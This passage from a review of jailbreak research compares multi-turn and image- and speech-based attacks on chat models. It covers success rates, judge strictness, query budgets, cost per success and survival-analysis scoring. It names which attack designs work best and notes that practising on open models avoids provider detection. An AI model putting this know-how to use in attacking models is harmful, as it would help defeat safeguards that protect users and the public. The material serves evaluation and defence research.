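| Chain of Attack | Harmless | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44% | 42% |
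| Chain of Attack | Harmless | GPT-5 | 2% | 0% |
| iDecep | Harmless | GPT-4o | 96% | 97% |
| iDecep | Harmless | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 98% |
| iDecep | Harmless | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 65% |
| iDecep | Harmless | GPT-5 | 63% | 84% |

Adding pictures produces a large gain only on GPT-5. With 100 requests, the six-point difference on Claude Sonnet 4.5 could easily be chance. On GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, iDecep already succeeded almost every time, so pictures could add little.

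Most of the successes on GPT-5 were also indirect. In 61 of the 84 successes with pictures, the model avoided a direct answer but offered alternative material that the judge considered harmful. Other tests might score such replies as refusals. Direct successes also rose, from 12 without pictures to 23 with them, which still favours the attacker.

Harmless pictures never reduced an attack's success by more than two points, while pictures generated from the request reduced it by up to 32. This supports, but doesn't prove, the explanation that visibly harmful pictures make the model more likely to refuse. The two sets of experiments used different targets, and nobody has tested both kinds of picture on the same model.

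Single-message attacks test more cleanly what the visual form adds. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, encoded harmful requests in symbols and compared an image version with an equivalent text version. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the image version succeeded 40.9% of the time and the text version 10.7%. Their scoring was much more cautious than Das and colleagues'. Three judges voted, and the lowest rating counted when they disagreed. However, each request had five tries, and one success was enough. Azulay and colleagues conclude that safety training on text doesn't automatically extend to harmful intent in images. That is true of this model and this attack, but it doesn't fit well with the results on Llama-3.2-Vision.

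Zhang and colleagues describe wrappers as brittle, citing earlier work in which simple defences reduced their success almost to zero once the hidden request was exposed. In their own tests, FigStep did no better than a direct request on GPT-5, which supports that description, but it succeeded almost three times as often as a direct request on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer wrappers can still work where older ones fail. *DMN* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) spreads a request over several images and reports success rates above 90% on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

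Pictures earlier in a conversation can even make a model safer. *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety* (2026) reports that harmful requests succeeded much less often after a model had used an image tool that returned a picture than when they were sent directly. An earlier text-only turn made little difference, so the returned picture seems to matter, not just the extra turn. An attacker who adds image work to a conversation may therefore make the attack less likely to succeed.

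The three multi-turn studies that used pictures, by Das, Choi, Zhang and their colleagues, tested no models released after 2025. *PHANTOM* (2026) tests a large dataset of image attacks on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Claude models resisted about as well as Gemini, while OpenAI's GPT models appeared less robust. The Claude models were also much more likely to refuse outright, and the GPT models were the least likely. Differences between developers therefore persist in 2026 models, although these results don't isolate the effect of the picture.

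### Speech and mixed inputs

Much of the testing of models that accept speech has so far reused attacks from text. The survey *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) describes one group of benchmarks that converts existing text jailbreaks into synthetic speech, and another that varies properties of the voice such as pitch, accent or emotion.

Speech by itself seems to give the attacker little advantage. *The Alignment Curse* (2026) compared text and audio attacks on four multimodal models, including GPT-4o's audio version. Text jailbreaks had the highest average success rate, so an attacker who can type would usually do worse by switching to speech. Text attacks converted to speech did about as well as attacks designed for audio, and often better.

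Combining the two can be much stronger, at least for an attacker with full access to the model. Krishnan, Stańczak and Klakow (2026), in *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models*, optimised text and audio inputs together on four speech models. The combined attack succeeded 1.5 to 20 times as often as attacks on text or audio alone. The method uses gradients, which measure how tiny changes in the input affect the model's output. A black-box attacker can't compute them, so the result is weak evidence about most multi-turn work.

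Research on multi-turn spoken conversations has barely started. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) built a set of unsafe multi-turn spoken dialogues because existing open data on toxic speech lacked conversational structure, such as turn-taking and intent that develops over time. It used them to test whether audio models can recognise unsafe dialogue. It did not measure how often a gradual attack succeeds when the attacker speaks, compared with the same attack in text.

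## Success rates in chat tests and how judges and budgets change them

Most of the evidence on how often multi-turn jailbreaks succeed comes from text-only tests. These tests cover more attacks and models than tests with images, and their success rates range from under 1% to over 99%. Differences between target models explain part of that range, but the budget and the judge can matter as much. The success rate of one attack on one model fell by 69 percentage points when researchers scored the same replies more strictly.

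### Human testers against defended models

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues at the data company Scale (2024) tested whether people could break defences with reported attack success rates below 10%. Those rates came only from automated attacks that sent a single message. Human testers who could hold a conversation succeeded on more than 70% of requests from HarmBench. They also recovered biosecurity knowledge from models whose developers had tried to remove it through "unlearning", which is training meant to delete specific information.

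Li and colleagues gave the automated attacks a fair chance by running six of them and also computing a combined score, which counted a request as broken if any of the six succeeded. The comparison with human testers shows that the reported single-digit rates were far too optimistic. But the human testers held conversations, while the automated attacks sent single messages, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from the extra turns and how much from human skill.

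The project left behind a collection of 537 jailbreak conversations with 2,912 attacker messages, about five per conversation. Later researchers tested new models by sending them the recorded messages. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger collection of this kind, with 10,389 prewritten conversations of two to six turns. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, but they may understate what a live attacker could do, because the recorded attacker can't react to the replies. Selection biases the results in the other direction. The *MultiBreak* pipeline kept conversations that had already succeeded often against a panel of models, so a high success rate is partly a result of how the test was built. *MultiBreak* also reports success within one, five and ten tries, which gives three different rates for each model on the same conversations.

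### Fifteen commercial models

Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) is one of the broadest tests of commercial models. It covered 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single-turn attacks and an average of about 466 multi-turn attacks. Success rates across the models ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% for single-turn attacks and from 7.9% to 88.3% for multi-turn attacks. The security news site SC Media published both rates for some of the models.

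| Target model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Twelve of the 15 models did worse under multi-turn attack. GPT-5.4 refused nearly all the single messages but failed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks. An earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, also reported higher multi-turn success rates, at two to ten times the single-turn rates, with a maximum of 92.8% on Mistral Large-2.

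Unlike the other 12 models, Amazon's three Nova models had lower attack success rates in multi-turn tests than in single-turn tests. The difference has to come from the tests rather than from any protection a conversation gives, because an attacker with several turns can always open with a message that would have worked on its own. Conley and Chang used separate material for the two formats, with different categories and tactics, and didn't match it request by request. The single-turn set included tactics that worked especially well on the Nova models, and the multi-turn attackers may not have used them. The same mismatch affects the other 12 models, so the gap between their two rates doesn't cleanly measure the effect of extra turns.

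It is also unclear what counts as one "multi-turn attack" in this study. Conley and Chang count 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 4.8 per conversation. An attack might be a single exchange or a complete dialogue under one of the five main strategies they tested. In either case, the success rate is a share of attacks, and the share of conversations with at least one success could be considerably higher. For Claude Opus 4.5, it could be as high as 54% (4.8 × 11.2%) if no conversation contained more than one success. Most other studies count a request as broken if any part of the attack on it succeeds, so Cisco's rates should look low beside theirs.

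Small differences in the table could be due to chance. With about 466 attacks per model, the 95% margin of error is roughly 2.4 points for Nova 2 Lite and 2.9 points for Claude Opus 4.5, and these margins would be wider if attacks in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together. The data aren't enough to show that Nova 2 Lite resists multi-turn attacks better than Claude Opus 4.5, but the gap between either of them and Gemini 3 Pro is far too large to be chance.

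The study's most useful comparison is between Grok 4.1 Fast with and without its reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before it answers. Turning reasoning on cut the multi-turn success rate from 88.3% to 43.5%. Both versions faced the same test, so the problems with counting and matching don't affect this result much. A success rate for Grok 4.1 Fast would be nearly meaningless without stating whether reasoning was on.

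Cisco has a commercial interest in these findings. According to its data sheet, its AI Defense product tests customers' models and places guardrails around running applications. SC Media quotes the company's conclusion that "the security perimeter has to move outside the model", and Cisco sells that kind of protection. That is no reason to reject the numbers, but outsiders can check little of the work behind them. Cisco's team selected the prompts, partly for their high success rates, and its own pipeline decided which attacks had succeeded. Conley and Chang did not review those decisions and don't explain how much of the labelling people did. They tested the models without the filters and system prompts of a finished product. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang says that guardrails reduce the risk but do not remove it.

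### What the 97% figure counts

Skilled human testers are expensive, so several groups have tried to automate their work. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, gave four reasoning models written instructions to jailbreak nine target models and let them run the conversations unaided. The attackers pursued 70 harmful requests in seven categories, for ten turns each. The headline success rate was 97.14%.

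That figure means that 68 of the 70 requests received the highest harm score in at least one conversation. Each request was tried in 36 conversations, one for each pairing of an attacker and a target. If all 36 had the same, independent chance of success, about 9% per conversation would be enough to produce a 97% rate. The real chances varied widely between pairings, so the 9% is only an illustration, but it shows that a best-of-36 rate can be far higher than the success rate of a single conversation.

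The rates for individual models are more informative, although each still combines several pairings. DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring reply to at least one of the four attackers on 90% of requests, GPT-4o on 61.4%, o4-mini on 34.3% and Claude 4 Sonnet on 2.9% (two of 70). Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one target on 90% of requests and Qwen3 235B on only 12.9%, partly because Qwen3 often revealed its tactics to the target. Individual replies rarely received the top score, with shares ranging from 2.3% for drugs to 7.9% for cybercrime.

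Hagendorff and colleagues ran two control tests. When they sent the 70 requests directly to the targets, no model gave a top-scoring reply to more than three of them, so the conversations made a difference. They also replaced the reasoning attackers with DeepSeek-V3, a model without a reasoning mode, on ten of the requests. Only four of its 900 conversation turns drew a top-scoring reply. They conclude that reasoning ability is essential for an attacker, but one non-reasoning model is narrow evidence for that. Qwen3 does reason and still failed, so reasoning alone isn't enough.

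The study is good evidence that off-the-shelf models can do work that used to need experienced people, but weaker evidence about how safe any target is, because the targets date from 2025 or earlier.

### Baseline rates on 2026 models

Wei and colleagues, whose replays showed that attacks often need only their last few messages, tested newer targets in a second experiment. They ran two automated attacks, X-Teaming and ActorBreaker, on the 159 requests in a standard subset of HarmBench. ActorBreaker plans its conversations in advance. Each conversation lasted up to five turns, and if it failed, the attack continued it for up to five more. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as success.

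| Target model | X-Teaming, 5 turns | X-Teaming, up to 10 turns | ActorBreaker, 5 turns | ActorBreaker, up to 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5% | 90.6% | 32.7% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 67.9% | 81.1% | 37.1% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 54.7% | 26.4% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.9% | 34.0% | 11.3% | 15.7% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 15.1% | 18.2% | 13.2% | 23.9% |
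| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 22.0% | 8.2% | 15.1% |

The first two models are older and resisted less well than the other four. GPT-5.6 Luna gave a harmful answer to X-Teaming on 22 of the 159 requests, compared with 128 for Llama-3.3-70B, but Gemini 3.8 Flash still gave one on 74.

These figures probably understate what is possible against the newer models. Both attacks used Qwen2.5-32B, a 2024 model, to write the attacker's messages, and the study of reasoning models found very large differences between attackers. The extra five turns also raised every rate in the table, so the five-turn figures aren't upper limits. Wei and colleagues then tried continuing the failed conversations differently, by going back to the most successful point and keeping only the history needed to reach it. X-Teaming then reached 33.9% on GPT-5.6 Luna and 63.5% on Gemini 3.8 Flash. Finding that shorter history takes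 extra replays, so these rates and the earlier ones don't come from equal numbers of target queries.

### Five attacks under equal conditions

Researchers usually publish a new attack with its own budget and judge, then compare its success rate with rates from earlier papers. MT-JailBench (Zhang and colleagues) shows how misleading these comparisons can be. It rebuilt five attacks (Crescendo, Chain of Attack, ActorBreaker, Foot-in-the-Door and X-Teaming) in one framework and ran them on the same 159 HarmBench requests.

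They varied the budget first. In the "abundant" condition, each attack kept the settings from its original paper, which allowed up to 50 interactions with the target. In the "limited" condition, each attack had the ten-interaction limit described earlier and could not restart after failing.

They then varied the judge. The first set of scores had come from each attack's own judge. Two attacks each had a judge that gives a yes-or-no verdict, and the other three shared one that scores replies from 1 to 5. The stricter scoring counted a reply only if all three judges rated it a success.

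| Target and attack | Own judge, up to 50 interactions | Own judge, up to 10 | All three judges, up to 50 | All three judges, up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | | | | |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
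| **GPT-5** | | | | |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |

On GPT-5, the smaller budget lowered success rates by 35 points for Chain of Attack, 25 for X-Teaming and 20 for ActorBreaker, while Crescendo's rate hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to what each attack does after a failure. ActorBreaker and X-Teaming start again with a new plan, and Chain of Attack keeps returning to earlier points in the conversation, all of which takes many interactions. The limited condition also forbids restarts, so the drops reflect both fewer interactions and the removal of part of the attack.

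Crescendo's success rate on GPT-4o rose by five points when its budget shrank. A smaller budget can't help an attacker, so the eight additional successes are probably due to chance. They give a rough idea of how much a rate on 159 requests can vary between runs, so a difference of that size between two attacks is weak evidence that one is better.

The choice of judge had an even larger effect on some attacks. Foot-in-the-Door succeeded on 138 of the 159 requests against GPT-4o according to its own judge, but on 28 when all three judges had to agree. Its judge classifies replies as "safe" or "unsafe", so a somewhat unsafe reply can count as a success without giving the attacker what they requested. Chain of Attack also has a lenient yes-or-no judge, and the two judges usually gave similar rates. But on Foot-in-the-Door's replies, Chain of Attack's judge found fewer than half as many successes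 as Foot-in-the-Door's own. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a judge designed alongside an attack may fit that attack too closely and inflate its results.

The strict figures can undercount successes. If each judge independently missed 10% of genuine successes, a rule requiring all three to agree would miss 27% of them (1 − 0.9³). Re-scoring may also understate the success of attacks with lenient judges, because an attack that stops as soon as its own judge reports success might have satisfied a stricter one with another turn or two. On the other hand, all three judges are language models and may make the same mistakes, so some harmless replies could pass all of them. The true rate for Foot-in-the-Door on GPT-4o is probably between 17.6% and 86.8%, and the experiment can't narrow that range much.

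With both controls in place, Crescendo rises from fourth to first on GPT-4o, while Chain of Attack falls from first to third and Foot-in-the-Door from third to last. Crescendo, the oldest and simplest of the five attacks, is the strongest on three of the four target models, and X-Teaming is the strongest on GPT-5. Much of the apparent progress since Crescendo seems to come from larger budgets and more lenient judges.

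Zhang and colleagues also swapped parts between the attacks to see which part matters most. How the attacker's messages were written explained most of the variation in success. How failed messages were repaired and when the attack retried made a moderate difference. The two strongest attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming, write each message in response to the conversation so far. The other three plan their messages in advance and only adjust them.

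X-Teaming works from a list of different plans, while Crescendo follows one fixed approach with some randomness in the wording. Over 15 complete runs per request, Crescendo's way of writing messages gained most of its successes in the first few runs. X-Teaming's caught up slowly until the two reached similar rates, so repeating an attack was about as productive as planning a new one.

In a last experiment, the group combined the strongest parts of Crescendo and X-Teaming and compared the hybrid with the two originals on 21 target models, using the 1-to-5 judge and a fixed budget. The hybrid had the highest success rate on 19 models. It reached 99.4% on Ministral 3 8B, a small open model, and 38.7% on GPT-5. Crescendo alone did best on the other two, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (30.8%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (21.4%).

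The choice of attack can change which model looks safer. X-Teaming succeeded on 40.3% of requests against Gemini 3 Pro and 62.3% against Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning. Crescendo reversed the order, with 62.9% against Gemini and 49.7% against Grok. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, X-Teaming succeeded on only 3.1% of requests, but Crescendo succeeded ten times as often. Cisco's figure for the same model is 13.0%. All of these studies rank the Claude models among the more resistant, so that broad finding is fairly solid, but no single percentage describes how easy a model is to jailbreak.

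### What a successful reply is worth

A success rate on a fixed list of requests depends on which requests are on the list. In Cisco's test, 46 of 75 multi-turn attacks about murder succeeded, compared with two of 54 about bomb threats. Conley and Chang warn that their rates describe a deliberately difficult set of prompts and don't estimate how often such attacks succeed in the real world. A high rate shows that a model can fail in this way, and a comparison under equal conditions can show whether a defence or a setting such as reasoning mode helps. A low rate is weaker evidence, because a different attack may do much better. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 3.1% under X-Teaming would have been a poor guide to its behaviour under Crescendo.

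The rate also doesn't measure whether the harmful text would work. This hardly matters for some requests, such as those for hate speech, which does its harm as text and which a judge can recognise by reading. But instructions for a weapon or a piece of malicious code are harmful mainly if they work, and a judge that only reads the reply can't establish that. Hagendorff and colleagues set a demanding standard, reserving their top score for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow, but they acknowledge that they couldn't confirm the accuracy of all the replies or rule out invented content. They checked some by hand, but they couldn't run the harmful code in every case.

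The three researchers also scored 100 replies themselves, and their average scores matched the judge models' very closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.925 (1 would be perfect agreement). The judges agreed with each other only moderately on the exact score for a reply. The comparison shows that the models rate replies much as people do, but it gives little evidence of whether the instructions would work, because the human readers were also judging by appearance.

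In X-Teaming and several similar attacks, the judge's scores guide the conversation and show the attacker when to stop. Real attackers who want dangerous instructions from a chat model must decide for themselves whether an answer is correct, and people who need such instructions often lack the knowledge to judge them. A static test counts a convincing but wrong answer as a success, while a real attacker may discover the mistake only when trying to use it.

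## How many queries an attack spends, and how to score success against cost

Two of the attacks that use images have figures for how much interaction they needed. Choi and colleagues counted MAPA's queries to the target model, and Zhang and colleagues, who defined visual exclusivity, counted the turns in MM-Plan's conversations. Both attacks succeeded more often than earlier ones, and these counts show how much of that success came from extra tries.

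### Where the queries go

A finished conversation leaves out retries after a refusal, and it can leave out other queries too. The attacker can send several versions of a message and keep only the most useful reply. If a later reply suggests that an earlier exchange was a mistake, the attacker can delete that exchange and redo it, which wastes the queries already spent on it. If the whole conversation fails, the attacker can start another with a new plan.

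MAPA does all four. It collects three candidate replies for each message, so a conversation that reaches the five-turn limit takes at least 15 queries. Redoing a turn adds at least three more. On 60 HarmBench requests, MAPA averaged 16.5 target queries per request against Qwen2.5-VL, 17.9 against LLaVA and 34.3 against Llama-3.2-Vision.

Because a conversation has at most five turns, at least 11 of the 16.5 queries MAPA averages on Qwen (70%) produced replies that don't appear in the final transcript. On Llama, the share was at least 85%. Choi and colleagues formally define the ideal attack as the one that succeeds in the fewest turns. MAPA never uses more than five turns, but it averages at least three times that many queries on Qwen and nearly seven times as many on Llama.

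The average on Llama includes five requests on which MAPA failed, while the average on Qwen includes no failures. MAPA makes up to three attempts per request and stops early only if it succeeds, so each failure used all three.

These counts exclude the calls MAPA makes in each round to a model that writes the attacker's messages, a model that adapts them to a picture, an image generator and a judge.

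### Planning the conversation in advance

Zhang and colleagues chose advance planning for MM-Plan partly to save queries. If an attacker considers K possible messages at each of N turns, there are K^N possible conversations, or 1,024 when K = 4 and N = 5. A planner that writes four complete conversations and runs each once sends only K × N = 20 messages.

This comparison mixes units, since 1,024 is a number of conversations and 20 is a number of messages. Counting both in queries makes the gap larger. Searching every branch takes 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,364 queries, even when conversations that begin the same way share their early exchanges.

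Practical attacks don't search every branch. A "greedy" search tries K messages at each turn, keeps the best reply and continues only from there.

| Method, with K = 4 and N = 5 | Target queries | Complete conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Search every branch | 1,364 | 1,024 |
| Keep the best of four replies at each turn | 20 | 1 |
| Run four complete plans | 20 | 4 |
| Run one plan from a trained planner | 5 | 1 |

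MAPA is a greedy search with three candidates and some redone turns, so compared with a real attack, planning in advance saves far fewer queries than the exponential formula suggests. In practice, training saves the most queries, because afterward the planner writes one plan per request and the target answers each message once.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA*, apply the same idea to text-only attacks. Each extra turn multiplies the possible replies as well as the possible messages, so their attacker model ignores the replies and searches only over messages. They also argue that an attacker who reacts to every reply can follow the target's polite deflections into a harmless discussion. With one attempt per request, SEMA succeeded on an average of 80.1% of requests from AdvBench, another standard list, across three target models.

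A fixed plan can't adjust to an unexpected refusal, and the two attacks without such a plan were the strongest in MT-JailBench's comparison. The comparison didn't include attackers trained by reinforcement learning, such as MM-Plan and SEMA, so it doesn't settle which approach is better.

MM-Plan's conversations averaged three to four turns on open models and five to eight on proprietary ones. Crescendo and the Safety Snowball Agent, an attack that adds related pictures as it goes, often came close to the ten-turn limit. Zhang and colleagues credit the difference to planning, but some of it comes from how failed conversations end. A failed MM-Plan conversation stops at the end of its plan, while a failed Crescendo conversation can continue to the limit. Crescendo failed on 82% of requests against Claude Sonnet 4.5. If those failures all ran to ten turns, its average would have been about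 0.18 × 5 + 0.82 × 10 = 9.1 turns even if every success had come at turn 5. Training also penalised MM-Plan for long conversations, which an untrained attack has no similar reason to avoid.

Dividing average turns by the success rate gives a fairer comparison because it accounts for failed attempts. By this measure, MM-Plan still does much better than Crescendo on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 11 to 17 turns per success against roughly 50. These figures are derived, and they hold only if the published averages include failed conversations.

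They also leave out the conversations used to train MM-Plan. Training went through 80 examples ten times, with four plans per example each time, for a total of 3,200 conversations. Zhang and colleagues estimate that running one plan against a commercial model costs about $0.01 and that training against a model such as GPT-5 costs about $30, which is consistent with that count. MM-Plan then succeeded on 44 of the 320 test requests against GPT-5, so training adds about 73 conversations per success to the seven needed in the test. Training and testing together cost only about $0.75 per success.

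For an attacker worried about detection, the number of practice conversations may matter more than their price, since GPT-5's provider could see thousands of conversations about harmful subjects from the same customer. Practising against an open model on the attacker's own hardware avoids this, but the attack then works less well, as it did when a planner trained on Qwen attacked Claude Sonnet 4.5. More practice helped only a little when Zhang and colleagues quadrupled the number of plans per example, raising the success rate by five to six points.

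### Queries per success

For attacks that use retries, the comparable figure is queries per success, the earlier cost per success measured in target queries. The data come from Choi and colleagues, who added up all the target queries MAPA used on the 60 requests and gave three earlier text attacks similar query budgets. Each of those attacks ran repeatedly over the same requests until it used up its budget. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

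| Target model | Attack | Success rate | Queries per request | Queries per success (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | MAPA | 100% | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Chain of Attack | 86.7% | 20.0 | 23.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | ActorAttack | 48.3% | 18.5 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Foot-in-the-Door | 50.0% | 26.9 | 53.7 |
| LLaVA | MAPA | 98.3% | 17.9 | 18.2 |
| LLaVA | Chain of Attack | 83.3% | 20.2 | 24.2 |
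| LLaVA | ActorAttack | 65.0% | 22.5 | 34.6 |
| LLaVA | Foot-in-the-Door | 75.0% | 24.5 | 32.6 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | MAPA | 91.7% | 34.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | Chain of Attack | 85.0% | 34.3 | 40.4 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | ActorAttack | 71.7% | 35.4 | 49.4 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | Foot-in-the-Door | 85.0% | 34.5 | 40.6 |

On Qwen, Foot-in-the-Door used more than three times as many queries per success as MAPA (26.9/0.50 compared with 16.5/1.00). But the query budgets were not equal, because Foot-in-the-Door used 63% more queries per request. If it had achieved all its successes within MAPA's 16.5 queries per request, it would still have used 32.9 per success, twice MAPA's figure.

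On Llama, where the budgets match closely, MAPA and Chain of Attack differ by only three queries per success. MAPA succeeded on 55 of the 60 requests and Chain of Attack on 51, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The extra runs also narrowed the differences in success rate. In the ordinary comparison, MAPA led Chain of Attack by an average of 26 points. With similar budgets, Chain of Attack reached 85.0% and the gap shrank to 12 points. ActorAttack's average rose from 27.2% to 61.7%. More than half of MAPA's lead over Chain of Attack therefore came from its larger query budget. This fits MT-JailBench's finding that the interaction limit can determine how attacks rank.

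Queries per success is an average over many requests, so it suits an attacker who would be satisfied with an answer to any of them. An attacker who wants one particular answer may need a very different number of queries. If half the requests succeed after ten queries and the other half never succeed, the average describes neither group well.

### Why repeating an attempt helps less than expected

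With the earlier formula for m independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ, a tester could measure p with one attempt per request and calculate the success rate for any m. Choi and colleagues' tests of several versions of MAPA on 30 requests show how inaccurate that calculation can be.

| Target model | One attempt | Three attempts, calculated | Three plain repeats | Three attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
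| LLaVA | 83.3% | 99.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 86.7% | 99.8% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 70.0% | 97.3% | 76.7% | 86.7% |

On Llama, one attempt succeeded on 21 of the 30 requests. Two more attempts at each of the remaining nine succeeded on two, though eight successes would be expected if the attempts were independent and the requests equally hard. On Qwen, the repeats succeeded on none of the four remaining requests.

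One reason, as Nguyen and colleagues warned, is that requests differ in difficulty. Suppose a single attempt succeeds half the time on average. If every request has a 50% chance, three attempts succeed on 87.5% of them. If half the requests have a 90% chance and the other half 10%, three attempts succeed on 99.9% of the first half but only 27.1% of the second, or 63.5% overall. Whenever requests differ in difficulty, using the average p in the formula overestimates the success of repeated attempts.

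The attempts also weren't independent. Choi and colleagues set the target models to always give the same reply to the same input, so a new attempt could differ only through the attacker's wording. Commercial chat models usually vary their replies, so repeating the same input could be more useful against them.

The formula can also give too low a success rate if an attack improves with each failure. In MAPA's full version, the attacker model reads the failed plan and the target's last reply before it writes a new plan. On Llama, this succeeded on three more requests than plain repetition, although the total was still well below the calculated rate. On Qwen it made no difference. With 30 requests, a difference of three is weak evidence that feedback helps, but the gap between either version's success rate and the calculated rate is much larger.

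### Scoring how early an attack succeeds

Two attacks can reach the same success rate at very different speeds. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) measure this in *Helpful to a Fault* with methods from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long events take to happen. They developed the approach for tool-using agents, but it applies equally to chat tests.

Let S be the number of the first attempt that succeeds on a request, with S = ∞ if none succeeds within the budget of S_max attempts. The discovery function is the probability that the attack has succeeded by attempt s:

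Dis(s) = Pr(S ≤ s)

At s = S_max, it equals the usual attack success rate. To summarise the whole curve in one number, Talokar and colleagues add up its values and call the result Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery (RMJD):

RMJD(S_max) = Dis(1) + Dis(2) + … + Dis(S_max)

RMJD is the average score over all requests. With a limit of five attempts, a request that succeeds on the first attempt scores 5, one that succeeds on the fifth scores 1, and one that never succeeds scores 0. A higher RMJD means the attack succeeds earlier or more often.

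The table compares three hypothetical attacks that all reach a 70% success rate after five attempts. The middle one has the same chance of success at every attempt (about 21.4%), as in the simple formula.

| Attack | Dis(1) | Dis(2) | Dis(3) | Dis(4) | Dis(5) | RMJD(5) | Average attempts used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early successes | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 3.13 | 2.57 |
| Constant chance | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 2.43 | 3.27 |
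| Late successes | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 2.00 | 3.70 |

Both attacks have a 70% success rate, so a table of success rates would show no difference between them. The last column is computed from the same curve. An attacker who stops after a success makes attempt s only if the first s − 1 attempts failed, so the average number of attempts is 1 plus the sum of 1 − Dis(s) for s from 1 to 4. Dividing that average by the success rate gives 3.7 attempts per success for the early attack and 5.3 for the late one.

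The shape of the curve also shows whether further attempts are worth making. The hazard is the chance that an attempt succeeds if all earlier attempts have failed. The early attack's hazard falls from 0.50 at the first attempt to 0.06 at the fifth, because the attack has already succeeded on the easy requests. The late attack's hazard rises from 0.10 to 0.33 over the same attempts, so a tester who stopped after five would probably badly underestimate its success rate.

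Talokar and colleagues also use the Cox model, a standard statistical model, to estimate how much a factor such as the attack's language multiplies the hazard. They compare languages within each harmful request, so a language doesn't look safer only because its requests were harder. The model assumes the multiplier is the same at every attempt. The invented attacks above would violate this assumption, since the early attack's hazard is five times the late one's at the first attempt but only about a fifth of it at the last.

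Real tests also contain requests that don't break within the limit. Talokar and colleagues treat these as "censored", meaning that the first success, if there is one, lies beyond the limit. They estimate the curve with the Kaplan–Meier method, which can also handle requests that a tester abandons early. Suppose the first attempt breaks two of ten requests, the tester abandons three of the other eight, and a second attempt breaks one of the remaining five. The simple share of broken requests is 30%. The Kaplan–Meier method instead multiplies the shares of tested requests that survived each attempt, 8/10 × 4/5 = 0.64, which makes Dis(2) 36%.

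This estimate is fair only if the abandoned requests would have broken as often as the others. That would probably not be true if a provider suspended the tester's account because some conversations looked especially suspicious. Talokar and colleagues didn't face this problem because every unbroken request in their tests ran to the limit of ten attempts, so their estimate is just the share of requests broken so far.

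RMJD depends on S_max, so its values are comparable only at the same S_max. It also counts attempts, which may use very different numbers of queries. If every attempt of the early attack took ten queries and every attempt of the late attack took three, the early attack would use about 26 queries per request and the late one about 11, although the early attack has the higher RMJD. The same formulas work if s counts queries to the target model instead of attempts, and the resulting curve would be more useful to a defender.

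Some public trackers report one point on such a curve. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives results from the startup Gray Swan for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model processes. Within 15 attacks, prompt injection succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The stated limit of 15 makes these rates much easier to interpret, but they don't show whether attacks on Nemotron usually succeeded on the first attempt or the fifteenth.

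### Cost in dollars

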